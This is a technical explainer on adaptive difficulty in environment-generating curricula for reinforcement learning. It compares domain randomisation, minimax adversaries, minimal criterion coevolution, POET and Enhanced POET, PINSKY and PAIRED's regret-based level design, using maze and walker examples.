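# Adaptive difficulty thresholds in environment-generating curricula

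## How a program can generate its own training environments

An environment-generating curriculum is a method of training an artificial agent in which a program builds the simulated worlds where the agent practises and chooses them to suit the agent's current ability. More commonly, engineers build the worlds themselves. This works as long as they can list the situations that matter, but agents tend to fit closely to the worlds they trained in and then fail in others. Engineers can also sort their worlds from easy to hard by some measure, such as the distance to a goal. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, doubts that this scales, because it is hard to say what the measure would be for a robot walking over varied terrain. A program that chooses the worlds needs a test of which ones are worth training on now, and the answer has to change as the agent improves.

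Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be zero most of the time. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into probabilities of actions. One complete attempt is an episode, and the return is the total reward over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward t steps away is then multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Many methods also train a value estimate, which predicts the remaining return from the current situation. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the estimate predicted and less likely if it turns out worse. The agent can't learn anything when every action leads to the same result.

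### Levels, students and teachers

The grid maze in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) is a good running example. The maze is 15 × 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 13 × 13 = 169 tiles to fill. A program puts the agent on one tile, the goal on another and walls on up to 50 more. The agent gets only a 5 × 5 window of nearby tiles and the direction it is facing, so it has to explore. If it reaches the goal on step M of an episode that can last T steps, the reward is 1 − 0.9·(M/T), and if it never reaches the goal, the reward is zero. With T at 250, reaching the goal on step 50 gives a reward of 0.82, and reaching it on the last step gives 0.1.

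The rules of movement and the reward formula are the same in every maze, but the positions of the agent, the goal and the walls are free parameters. Each complete setting of these parameters, θ, defines one maze, called a level. Even in this toy example, the set of all settings, Θ, contains more than 10^47 mazes. An agent can train on only a tiny fraction of them, so the choice of mazes matters a lot.

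The agent in training is called the student, and whatever picks its levels is called the teacher. The teacher may be a neural network, a sorting rule or a random number generator. Dennis and colleagues use the term "unsupervised environment design" for choosing levels automatically from such a space, and they define a teacher mathematically as a function from the student's policy to a probability distribution over levels. In each round of training, the teacher produces levels for the current policy, the student trains on them, and the updated policy goes back to the teacher. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, writes the teacher's objective as a utility U(π, θ), which measures how good level θ is for a student with policy π. Methods differ largely in how they compute this utility.

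### Random levels and impossible levels

The simplest teacher gives every level the same utility. It ignores the student and draws the free parameters at random, a method called domain randomisation. This is a serious baseline that roboticists have used to make policies trained in simulation work on real robots. Jiang warns only that its distribution is arbitrary, so the levels most useful for learning may appear rarely or never.

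In the grid maze, for example, fifty walls placed at random make clutter, because a maze needs lines of walls with gaps in the right places. If each tile holds a wall with probability 0.3, the chance that a given column is solid except for a single doorway is about five in a million. The distribution of levels also stays the same throughout training, so later levels are no harder on average than early ones. Dennis and colleagues tested their students on layouts absent from training. Students trained with domain randomisation coped with scattered blocks, but never reached the goal in 50 attempts at each of two harder, human-designed layouts, Labyrinth and Maze.

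One way to make the teacher respond to the student is to reward the teacher whenever the student does badly. The utility of a level is then minus the student's return, and the teacher is a minimax adversary. But the adversary can seal off a goal with four wall tiles, or two if the goal is in a corner. The student's return is then zero, which is the best score the adversary can get. The student learns nothing, because all its actions lead to the same return and its value estimate soon predicts that return.

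Students trained against such an adversary reached the goal in 5 of 50 attempts (10%) at Labyrinth and in none at Maze. Five successes are too few to rank the adversary above random levels, and its students did markedly worse than the others on a plain grid with 50 scattered blocks. Dennis and colleagues also tried a population of three adversaries and three students. The mazes these students could solve were still about as long as those that students trained with domain randomisation could solve.

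The problem also arises outside mazes. In a simulation of a hopping robot, the adversary applied twisting forces to the robot's joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the experimenters used a hand-made schedule to raise the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to the same level. The schedule kept the task possible until the adversary was as strong as the robot. The robot's reward then fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of the run.

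Impossible levels hurt training even when the teacher isn't rewarded for making them. Dennis and colleagues tested a learned teacher whose reward did not favour impossible mazes, letting it go through the grid tile by tile and wall off as many tiles as it chose. Students ended up solving mazes with paths averaging about 2 steps, compared with about 15 when the teacher could place at most 50 walls. The researchers guess that an untrained teacher with that much freedom makes mostly impossible mazes, which give neither student nor teacher a signal to improve on.

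Each of the two simple teachers corresponds to an old rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown, and more training would not fix the gaps in those rules. Domain randomisation corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all cases as equally likely and maximises the average. The minimax adversary corresponds to maximin, which chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad. Dennis and colleagues give a small table of payoffs in which each rule fails.

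One argument against maximin compares two policies on two levels. Policy A scores 0 on both levels. Policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other, where success is impossible. Maximin selects A because A's worst score is 0 and B's is −1. The impossible level therefore determines the choice, and B's score of 100 has no effect.

An example with five levels and six policies shows a problem with choosing policies by their average score. One policy scores 75 on every level. Each of the other five scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, with a different weak level for each. If 75 counts as success, only the first policy succeeds on every level, but it averages 75 while the others average 80. Changing how often each level appears in training doesn't solve the problem, because at least one of the five uneven policies will still average 80 or more.

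A minimax adversary has no evidence that the student could have done better on a level. PAIRED, proposed by Dennis and colleagues, gets that evidence from a second agent and scores each level by regret, roughly the gap between the two agents' returns. An older approach uses no scores and keeps only levels that have already been solved.

### Minimal criterion coevolution

A minimal criterion is a test that a candidate passes or fails, with no extra credit for passing well. Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, trace it to Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's 2010 work on novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects simulated robots for behaving differently from earlier ones. The algorithm did poorly when robots could leave their maze, because they could wander around outside in endless new ways. Lehman and Stanley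 therefore let a robot compete on novelty only if it stayed inside.

Soros and colleagues varied the strictness of such a test in Chromaria, an artificial world where coloured creatures reproduce if they settle on ground close enough to their own colours. They fixed the required match at 75%, 87.5% or 95% for each run of 350,000 reproductions. In a control group, every creature reproduced, whatever it did. Evolution stagnated when the criterion was extremely strict and when there was none. Variety grew in an orderly way only with a criterion in between, which makes it hard to choose the threshold in advance.

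*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) replaced the preset number with a second population. One population consists of mazes and the other of small neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. The algorithm applies no other criterion, such as novelty, and keeps no archive of past behaviour. A single run produced a broad range of increasingly complex mazes, along with networks that could solve them.

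This test improves on the minimax adversary because it rules out impossible mazes. A maze with a sealed goal fails because no solver can reach the goal, and for every maze that passes, a solver has shown that it can be solved. But the test also rejects solvable mazes that no current solver can finish.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, use a thought experiment to explain a drawback of minimal criterion coevolution. Suppose some solver can get through a maze E, but no current solver can get through E′, a slightly harder variant in which, for example, one gap has closed and the route is six steps longer. If the solver of E trained on E′ for a reasonable time, it would learn the new route. Minimal criterion coevolution still deletes E′, the maze most worth practising on, because it tests only what the solvers can currently do.

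Wang and colleagues conclude that complexity can grow only by drift. Occasionally a mutation makes a maze harder in a way that some solver can already handle. The harder maze survives but has no advantage over an easy one, so there is no selection for difficulty. There is no selection for mastery among the solvers either, because a network that barely solves one maze meets its criterion as fully as one that solves fifty by the shortest route. Brant and Stanley's mazes did become more complex, so drift can have some effect, but it is an odd basis for a curriculum, which is meant to present the student with things it cannot yet do. POET, the system that Wang and colleagues built, would probably keep E′, because it admits levels on which current agents score neither too low nor too high.

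### Relative and absolute criteria

Adding one better solver to the population changes the verdict on E′ from fail to pass, even though the maze is unchanged. A test like this is a relative criterion, meaning that its verdict on a level depends on the current student or population. An absolute criterion gives a verdict that does not change with the student, the population or the curriculum.

Suppose a maze has 45 walls and a shortest route of 40 steps. A weak student never reaches the goal. A strong student reaches it in 60% of attempts, and after more training it reaches the goal every time. Suppose also that each student is the only solver around. Four possible tests then give these verdicts:

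| Test of the maze | Weak student | Strong student | Strong student, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one current solver solves it | fail | pass | pass |
| The student succeeds in 10–90% of attempts | fail (too hard) | pass | fail (too easy) |
| Some route leads from start to goal | pass | pass | pass |
| It has no more than 50 walls | pass | pass | pass |

The top two tests are relative and the bottom two absolute. A few lines of path-finding code can check for a route without using a student. No comparably fast check exists for a walking robot on rough ground, which is one reason to test environments with the current agents. The other reason is that absolute tests make poor curricula. An empty room and the hardest maze in Θ both pass the test "some route leads from start to goal" throughout training. To tell which of them is worth practising on now, a test has to take the student into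 account, so its results will change as the student learns.

Safety requirements, unlike difficulty thresholds, usually stay fixed as the student improves. If some of a maze's tiles are lava, the engineers might require that the student step on lava in no more than one episode in a hundred. This is a safety floor, a fixed requirement on how much harm the agent may do. It is the same for weak and strong students, and it does not loosen when the teacher moves on to harder mazes, even though those may well put more lava in the student's way. A curriculum needs to adjust its standard of difficulty whenever the student improves. Can the same training process also hold the student to a fixed safety requirement?

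## POET: admitting environments that are neither too easy nor too hard

POET keeps a population of environments and trains a separate agent in each one. Wang and colleagues tried it in 2019 on a simulated two-legged walker, where each environment is an obstacle course the walker has to cross. Each agent is a small neural network that reads 24 sensor values and drives the motors in the walker's hips and knees. A run starts with a single environment-agent pair, made up of flat ground and a network with random weights. The population grows to a fixed maximum, 20 pairs in the main experiments, and after that each new course replaces the oldest one.

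### Courses and scores

POET describes each course with a few numbers: the range of stump heights, the range of gap widths, the roughness of the ground and, in some runs, the size and number of stairs. It draws the obstacles at random from those ranges and stores the random seed so it can rebuild the same course later. To mutate a course, it moves some of the numbers up or down by a set step, such as 0.2 for stump height or 0.4 for gap width, and picks a new seed.

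An agent's score on a course is its total reward for one attempt. At each time step, the agent earns 130 times the distance it moved forward, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors. A fall subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. Otherwise, the attempt ends when the agent reaches the end of the course or after 2,000 steps. On flat ground, an agent that shuffled along in a crouch scored 309, and one that walked upright scored 349.

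### The loop

POET repeats three jobs. It trains each agent on its own course, makes new courses, and tries agents out on one another's courses.

For the training, Wang and colleagues used an evolution strategy, a method that improves a network by trying random changes to it. In each iteration, the program makes n = 512 copies of an agent with weights θ and adds a different random vector σε_i to each copy. It then runs every copy on the course and records its score E_i. The weights move by

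α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ E_i ε_i,

where α is the learning rate and σ sets the size of the random changes. The agent therefore shifts towards the changes that went with high scores. (The program actually uses the ranks of the scores, which reduces noise.) If a course is so hard that all 512 copies fall at the same stump, their scores barely differ and the step is mostly noise. On a very easy course there is little left to gain. POET screens new courses for difficulty to avoid both cases.

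At regular intervals it makes a batch of new courses. The pseudocode in the supplement to the 2019 paper has five steps:

1. Find every course whose own agent scores at least 200. These are the possible parents.
2. Pick parents at random and mutate them until there are 512 children.
3. Give each child a copy of its parent's agent, and drop the child if that agent scores below 50 or above 300.
4. Rank the remaining children by novelty. A child's novelty is the average distance between its list of numbers and the five nearest lists among all courses the population has ever held.
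5. Go down the ranking. For each child, try every agent in the population, both as it is and after one training step on the new course, and install the best. Check the 50–300 band again, and admit the child if it passes. Stop when the quota for the round is full.

So POET applies the band twice. The parent's agent is among the candidates in step 5, so the score should not fall between the checks, except by chance. The second check therefore mainly catches courses that looked suitable for the parent's agent but that another agent finds too easy. The first check uses only the parent's agent, so if that agent scores 20 on a child, POET drops the child even if another agent in the population would have scored 150. Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, describe a version that installs the best agent first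 and checks the band only afterwards, which would keep that child.

Wang and colleagues also give two different rules for choosing which children to admit when too many pass. In the main text they admit the lowest-scoring children first, but in the supplement they rank by novelty. The first rule would favour the hardest courses the band allows, while the second favours variety. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020), a revision of the system, describes only the novelty rule, which Stensby and colleagues also use.

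POET's third job is to transfer agents between courses. It periodically tests the agents from all other courses on each course, both as they are and after one training step there. If the best of them scores higher than the course's own agent, a copy replaces that agent, and the original continues on its own course.

### Four tests on one score

POET and its designers compare the same score with four different thresholds, which are easy to confuse:

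| Test | Threshold | Whose score | Result of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | at least 200 | the course's own agent | the course may have children |
| Admission | 50 to 300 | the parent's agent, then the best agent available | the child may join the population |
| Solved | at least 230, and the walker reaches the end | the course's own agent | the researchers count the course as solved |
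| Replacement | higher than the current agent's score | an agent from another course | a copy takes over the course |

POET applies the 50–300 band only when admitting a course. Any improvement is enough for a transfer between existing courses. Once admitted, a course stays in the population until it is the oldest, even if its agent's score later climbs to 340.

A course can have children before its agent has solved it, because reproduction requires a score of 200 and solving requires 230. A child course can also be admitted when an agent already solves it, because the admission band runs up to 300. Scores between 230 and 300 usually mean that the walker gets across but could do so faster or with less effort.

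### A fixed band and a moving score

The thresholds of 50 and 300 stay fixed during a run, but the agents change, so the same course can be rejected, later admitted, and then rejected again. Suppose mutation produces the same course at three different times, with gaps up to 3 units wide and stumps up to 1.2 high. This example uses invented scores and ignores novelty.

At iteration 2,000 the parent's agent has practised only on flat ground and low stumps. On a course with gaps, it clears one, falls into the next and scores 20, so POET rejects the course as too hard. By iteration 6,000 the parent's agent can jump most gaps but still falls about halfway along and scores 120. No other agent scores above 300, and POET admits the course. At iteration 15,000 the parent's agent runs through the course and scores 310, so POET now rejects it as too easy.

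A course E passes with agent θ if the agent's score on it satisfies 50 ≤ E(θ) ≤ 300. These limits are as fixed as a limit of 50 walls in a maze, but the criterion is relative because the score on a given course depends on the agent. Nobody has to raise the threshold during training, because as agents improve, they start to score above 300 on easy courses and reach 50 on courses that were too hard before.

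POET's difficulty filter works because the walker's score gives credit for part of a course. Unlike minimal criterion coevolution, POET can keep a course that its agent gets only halfway across. The partial score is a rough sign that training there might succeed, but an agent can also score 60 by walking up to a stump it will never get over.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Wang and colleagues graded courses by how many of three conditions they met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6 and a roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in the standard hard version of the walker task. They called a course challenging if it met one condition, very challenging if it met two and extremely challenging if it met all three. They ran POET three times, for up to 25,200 iterations and about ten days per run on 256 processor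 cores. In all three runs, POET created and solved courses of every grade. Challenging courses took an average of 638 iterations to solve after they first appeared, and extremely challenging ones took 2,178.

To test whether the same training method could solve these courses without POET, the researchers first ran the evolution strategy alone on five courses that POET had made and solved. They made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps. The best score on any course was 39.6, far below the 230 needed, because the walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles and avoid the penalty for falling.

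Wang and colleagues also compared POET with a tougher baseline, a hand-made curriculum. It started on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings in small steps towards one of POET's solved courses, moving on whenever the agent scored 200. They took six target courses from each POET run and tried each target five times. Each attempt had as many training steps as POET had used on the target and all its ancestors. Agents trained this way often solved the challenging courses, but they failed on the very challenging and extremely challenging ones.

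The comparison slightly favors POET because all the targets were courses it had already solved, and it never had to aim for any of them. Wang and colleagues accept that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Still, the experiment shows that a single sequence of steadily harder courses isn't enough to reach many of the courses POET solved.

The POET paper credits the difference to transferring agents between courses. In one run, an agent on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch, almost on its knees. At iteration 400, its course produced a new course with small stumps, where the new agent inherited the crouch and kept tripping. Over several hundred iterations, it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, a copy of this agent moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. Without the transfer, the original agent's walk barely changed after 3,000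 more iterations of training on flat ground.

Transfers of this kind happened often. In each of three runs, POET made nearly 19,000 replacement attempts, testing all the other agents on one course each time, and 53.62%, 49.26% and 48.89% of these attempts put a new agent in place. To see whether the transfers mattered, the researchers ran POET three more times without them. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses and covered less of the space of possible courses (p < 2.2 × 10^-16). The p-value makes the evidence for the difference in coverage look stronger than it is, because it comes from comparing 3,000 sampled courses when there were only three runs on each side. The failure to solve any extremely challenging courses is better evidence that transfers mattered.

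### Enhanced POET

By 2020 the researchers saw the transfer success rate of about one half as a warning. Scores are noisy, and a challenger had to beat the current agent only once, so many replacements were probably due to luck. The tests also took a lot of computation. POET gave every challenger a training step on the new course before scoring it, and each step takes 512 attempts. With 20 pairs, that is 19 × 512 = 9,728 attempts per course in every round of transfers.

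In Enhanced POET, a challenger replaces the current agent only if it beats the best of that agent's five most recent scores. It must do this before it gets a training step, and again afterward. In the original walker setup, this reduced the share of agents replaced from 50.44% to 22.31%. POET still reached the same difficulty and variety of courses with 79.7% of the former computation, so more than half of the old replacements were apparently unnecessary. Dropping the training step altogether worked badly, though, which suggests that some of the computation it uses is worthwhile.

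#### Measuring novelty by how agents rank

The original POET measures novelty from the numbers that describe a course, such as stump height, so someone has to choose the right numbers for each new kind of environment. Enhanced POET instead compares courses by how well different agents do on them. This measure is called Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization (PATA-EC).

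To measure how different two courses are, POET runs every current and archived agent on both. It clips the scores to a lower and an upper limit, so that all complete failures count the same and so do all easy successes. It then replaces each course's scores with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The distance between the two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

Suppose agents A, B and C score 120, 180 and 240 on one course, which gives the ranking (−0.5, 0, 0.5). On a second, harder course they score 80, 110 and 150. The order is the same, so the distance between the two courses is zero. On a third course, full of stumps, they score 200, 150 and 90. The ranking is now (0.5, 0, −0.5), and its distance from the others is √2, about 1.4. An agent that walks with one leg in the air might come last on flat ground and first among stumps, and a course that changes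 the ranking in this way probably needs a different skill.

Using the old course descriptions, POET needed 82.4% more computation with PATA-EC than with the hand-made measure to get the same results. That is a considerable increase, but the hand-made measure was designed for those courses. PATA-EC lets POET use environments that have no obvious list of features to compare.

Wang and colleagues replaced the list of stumps and gaps with a second small neural network, which takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations can add nodes and connections to this network, so the terrain can become more detailed with no preset limit. Comparing the parameters of two such networks would be a poor way to tell how their terrains differ, but the terrains can still be compared by how agents perform on them.

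#### Counting new challenges

The revised system also needed a measure of progress that didn't depend on stump heights, so the researchers used ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course counts only if it is neither too hard nor too easy when measured against every agent the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and the system eventually solves it.

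ANNECS is stricter than POET's admission test because it includes the archived agents. A population can lose a skill when POET replaces the agent that had it or retires that agent's course. A course that was once trivial could then fall within the 50–300 band and seem like a new challenge. ANNECS wouldn't count it, since an archived agent could already do it easily.

By this measure, the original POET kept up with Enhanced POET at first, then levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET was still adding courses at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000. These are medians of five runs each. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its encoding, which allows only a few regular obstacle shapes and eventually runs out of new combinations. The comparison changed the encoding and the algorithm together, so it can't separate their effects. But the explanation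 is plausible, because no selection rule can find courses that the encoding can't represent. Enhanced POET seems to have slowed because its courses had become harder, so agents took longer to reach the score of 200 that allows a course to reproduce.

The researchers repeated the comparison with direct training on 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs, testing PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as well as the evolution strategy. They trained each algorithm directly on each course, and also on a sequence that gradually raised the terrain from flat to full height. With the same amount of simulation as POET, these methods solved many of the early courses but none of the late ones.

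These runs produced specialist agents. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80 courses. No agent could solve all or even most of them, and agents often failed on courses older and generally easier than their own. POET is good at producing a solution for each course, but not at producing a single agent that can solve every course.

### Does the band work outside the walker?

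Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) object in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* that POET's designers set the band by hand for this one task. Its limits are specific to the scale of the walker's reward. In the grid maze from the previous section, the return is never more than 1, so a 50–300 band would reject every maze. Someone would have to find new limits by experiment, and again whenever the reward formula changed. Stensby and colleagues kept both the band and the reproduction threshold of 200 when they let POET evolve the walker's leg sizes as well as its controller, but they used the same simulator.

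Enhanced POET only partly addresses this objection. Its novelty measure, PATA-EC, no longer relies on hand-designed features, but admission still depends on two fixed limits. Jiang adds that to favor novel environments, POET needs either knowledge of the task, as in the original version, or a whole population of agents, as in Enhanced POET.

Filtering children by the band also wastes computation. In each round the original POET makes 512 children and runs an agent on every one, only to reject most of them. Stensby and colleagues made 20 at a time and admitted at most two. POET also discards the rejects, so a course that scores 20 today but might be ideal in a thousand iterations can return only if a mutation happens to recreate it. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues' own system, ACCEL, produced walker courses about as difficult as POET's with a small fraction of the simulation.

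#### From walking to video games

Adjusting the limits isn't always enough. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, noted that the band relies on the walker's continuous reward, and that POET's behaviour was still largely unknown because so few people had experimented with it. They adapted POET to simple video games in a system called PINSKY. In one game, the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while monsters chase them. The original scoring gave one point for the key, one for the door and one for each monster killed, so a player could score more by killing monsters than by winning.

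PINSKY judges levels with two reference players. A level is too easy if an agent making random moves can win it. It is too hard if Monte Carlo tree search, a planning program that simulates possible moves before choosing one, can't win it with 40 milliseconds per move. Neither player learns during training, so apart from luck, a level gets the same verdict whether the agents being trained are beginners or experts. PINSKY has thus replaced POET's relative test with an absolute one. Levels get harder mostly because random changes slightly favour adding objects and because old levels are removed.

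Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, tested removing this filter, using a reward that depended on winning or surviving. In games with one door, agents solved 90% and 83% of the levels in two runs with the filter, and 61% in a single run without it. In games with several doors, they solved 29% with the filter and 10% without it, in one run each. Part of the drop may be because the unfiltered runs contained impossible levels, but the levels also became much more alike without the filter. The result supports having some filter, but it can't show whether a moving one would be better or worse than PINSKY's fixed one.

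In the same study, the researchers grouped the levels by features such as the number of monsters and the length of the route. Most transfers stayed within a group, but by their count, between 39% and 75% of the solved levels in the filtered runs involved an agent from a different group. They conclude that these rarer transfers were crucial, though the figures show only that the transfers and the solutions occurred together.

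They also found that the replacement test works well only if the score measures progress. Under the original points system, an agent that killed two monsters could replace one that had killed only one but was closer to winning, and POET's rule would count this as progress. Once the reward depended on winning, there were fewer replacements, and agents solved more levels.

### What later work kept

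Stensby and colleagues compared POET with training on flat ground and with a simple hand-made curriculum, which rotated through flat ground and four courses with one type of obstacle each. The four obstacle courses got harder as the walkers improved. Over ten runs of each method, POET kept a wider variety of bodies. Its walkers did well on their own courses and on slightly altered versions, but the hand-made curriculum produced better walkers for the hardest unfamiliar courses. POET's runs were too short to reach very difficult terrain, so the comparison isn't a full test, but the result fits the earlier finding that POET produces specialists.

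Other researchers have kept POET's loop but changed where the new environments come from. The survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) treats POET as the foundation for work that evolves a robot's body, controller and surroundings together. Its examples include LLM-POET, in which a language model replaces random mutation as the source of new terrain for soft robots. A second survey, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), includes COvolve, in which a language model writes code for both levels and agents' controllers, and OMNI-EPIC, which filters new environments by how interesting they are.

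Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, depart further from POET by keeping the environments fixed and having a language model write new reward functions, each with its own policy. The system scores every policy under every reward and keeps a reward-policy pair only if the policy does at least as well on its own reward as any other policy in the population, and better than a policy that acts at random. Across four simulated environments with three runs each, the final policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without population-wide planning.

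This survival test needs no equivalent of POET's score thresholds of 50 and 300. It only compares policies under the same reward, so it doesn't matter whether that reward runs from 0 to 1 or from −100 to 350. But a reward that is trivial to earn can survive, as long as no other policy scores higher on it than its own.

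## PAIRED: difficulty measured as regret against a second agent

A walker may score 20 on an obstacle course because it is bad at jumping or because no walker could finish the course. POET rejects the course in both cases because it uses only the score. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, also runs a second agent on the same level. If that agent does well and the student doesn't, the level is possible and the student still has something to learn there. The difference between their returns is an estimate of regret, a quantity from decision theory.

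### Regret and minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the best result available in a situation and the result a decision-maker actually gets. Jiang explains it with an ice cream vendor who has to order stock before knowing the weather. The first three columns of numbers are profits in dollars:

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
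| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

In hot weather the best possible profit is 750, so a vendor with a medium order has a regret of 250. The same order has a regret of 50 in cold weather and none in warm weather, so its largest regret is 250. Under the minimax regret rule, the vendor chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the large order. The medium order has the best average profit and the best worst-case profit, so the vendor would choose it under the principle of insufficient reason or the maximin rule.

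Leonard Savage published the minimax regret rule in 1951. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), Milnor studied rules of this kind through the axioms they satisfy. Using Milnor's terms, Dennis and colleagues describe PAIRED as the teacher that corresponds to minimax regret.

For a student, the options are policies and the unknown situation is the level. If J(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, the regret of π on θ is

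Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of J(π′, θ) − J(π, θ),

and a minimax regret policy is one that minimises the maximum of this quantity over all levels in Θ. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes such a choice as uniformly nearest to optimal. Dennis and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the rewards, a minimax regret policy solves every solvable level if any single policy can.

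People sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that the two agree only in special cases. For example, they agree if the best achievable result is the same in every situation, because regret is then a constant minus the result. In mazes, the best achievable return varies. It is zero in a sealed maze, so every policy has zero regret there and the maze doesn't affect which policy is chosen.

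Under this rule, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the choice between the others. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) traces this awkward property back to the discussion of Savage's original paper. Suppose the vendor could also sell soup, for a profit of 500 in cold weather and nothing otherwise. Soup has a largest regret of 750, so the vendor would not choose it. But it raises the best cold-weather profit from 250 to 500, so the largest regret becomes 400 for the large order and 300 for the medium order, and the vendor should now order medium. Likewise, the regret of a level in a curriculum depends on which other policies the designers count as possible, and PAIRED has to settle this by training one.

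Dennis and colleagues also show that, for a finite problem with deterministic policies, some teacher can reproduce any decision rule that ranks policies and meets two weak conditions. The rule must never prefer one policy to another if the first policy's best result is below the second's worst, and it must treat policies as equal if they always get the same fixed return. The teacher picks levels for each policy, and ranking the policies by their average return on those levels gives the same order as the rule. Minimax regret meets both conditions, so in principle a teacher can implement it.

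### Estimating regret with a second agent

The definition requires the best possible return on each level. An engineer could estimate this for one maze by training an agent until it stopped improving, but doing so for every candidate maze would take far more compute than training the student. PAIRED instead trains one extra agent, the antagonist, alongside the student on the same levels. The teacher and the antagonist both receive more reward when the antagonist beats the student by a wider margin.

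Each agent plays a level several times. PAIRED then computes

estimated regret = the antagonist's best return − the student's average return.

Using the antagonist's best episode instead of its average can change the regret estimate substantially. Suppose both agents reach the goal in half of their attempts and earn a return of 0.8 when they do. Both average 0.4, so comparing averages gives a regret of zero. But a return of 0.8 is possible, so the student's true regret is at least 0.4. If the antagonist gets four attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 15/16. Its best return is then 0.75 on average, which gives an estimated regret of 0.35, close to that lower bound.

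As Jiang notes, the difference between two agents' expected returns cannot exceed the true regret, because no agent can beat the best policy. This guarantee is slightly weaker when the antagonist's best episode is used, because in a level with random events, a lucky antagonist can score more than the best policy would average.

The estimate can also be much too low. If neither agent ever solves a solvable level, its estimated regret is zero, the same as for a sealed maze. Minimal criterion coevolution has a similar limitation, because it keeps a maze only if a current agent can solve it. In PAIRED, however, one lucky success by the antagonist makes the estimate positive, which rewards the teacher for building similar mazes.

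### The training loop

One round of PAIRED in the grid maze goes as follows:

1. The teacher, a neural network, builds a maze. It places the agent, then the goal, then one wall on each of 50 further steps. Its inputs are the grid so far, the step number and a vector of random numbers, which lets it build a different maze each time. Placing a wall on an occupied tile has no effect, so it can also build mazes with fewer than 50 walls.
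2. The student plays several episodes in the maze.
3. The antagonist plays several episodes in the same maze.
4. PAIRED subtracts the student's average return from the antagonist's best return.
5. It updates all three networks with PPO. The teacher and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the student receives minus the regret.

In a variant of the last step, the student and the antagonist train on the ordinary maze reward, while the teacher still trains on regret. Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned to solve longer mazes. They suspect that regret is a noisy reward because it depends partly on the luck of another agent that the learner can't observe. Regret is also often negative for the student, so giving it all at once at the end would punish the student for reaching the goal. To avoid this, they spread the other agent's best return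 over the episode as a small penalty at every step. The students they tested on unfamiliar mazes had nevertheless trained on regret.

### Which level has the most regret?

Suppose the teacher can choose from four levels, and the antagonist is good enough to get the best return on each. The returns follow the maze formula from earlier, so a return of 0.7 means reaching the goal on about step 83 of 250, and 0.4 means about step 167.

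| Level | Best return | Student's return | Minimax adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short maze | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Long maze | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Sealed maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax adversary gets the same reward for the short, long and sealed mazes, so it has no reason to prefer one that the student could learn to solve. A teacher that maximises regret picks the short maze, which is the easiest level that the student fails. Dennis and colleagues argue that maximising regret generally leads the teacher to pick such levels. They compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from the psychology of learning for tasks just beyond what a learner can already do.

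The result depends on the speed bonus and the antagonist. If every success earned a return of 1, the short and long mazes would both have a regret of 1, so the teacher would not favor starting with the short one. If the antagonist could solve only the long maze, the teacher would start the student there.

As the student improves at the short maze, its regret there falls. Once the student's average return there passes 0.3, the short maze's regret drops below 0.4 and the long maze has the highest regret. If the student takes the best route whenever it succeeds, a return of 0.3 means a success rate of only about 43%. The teacher therefore moves on well before the student has mastered the short maze, and it has an incentive to return if the student gets worse there. Once the student's return reaches 0.7 in the short maze and 0.4 in the long one, all four regrets are zero and the teacher needs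 new levels.

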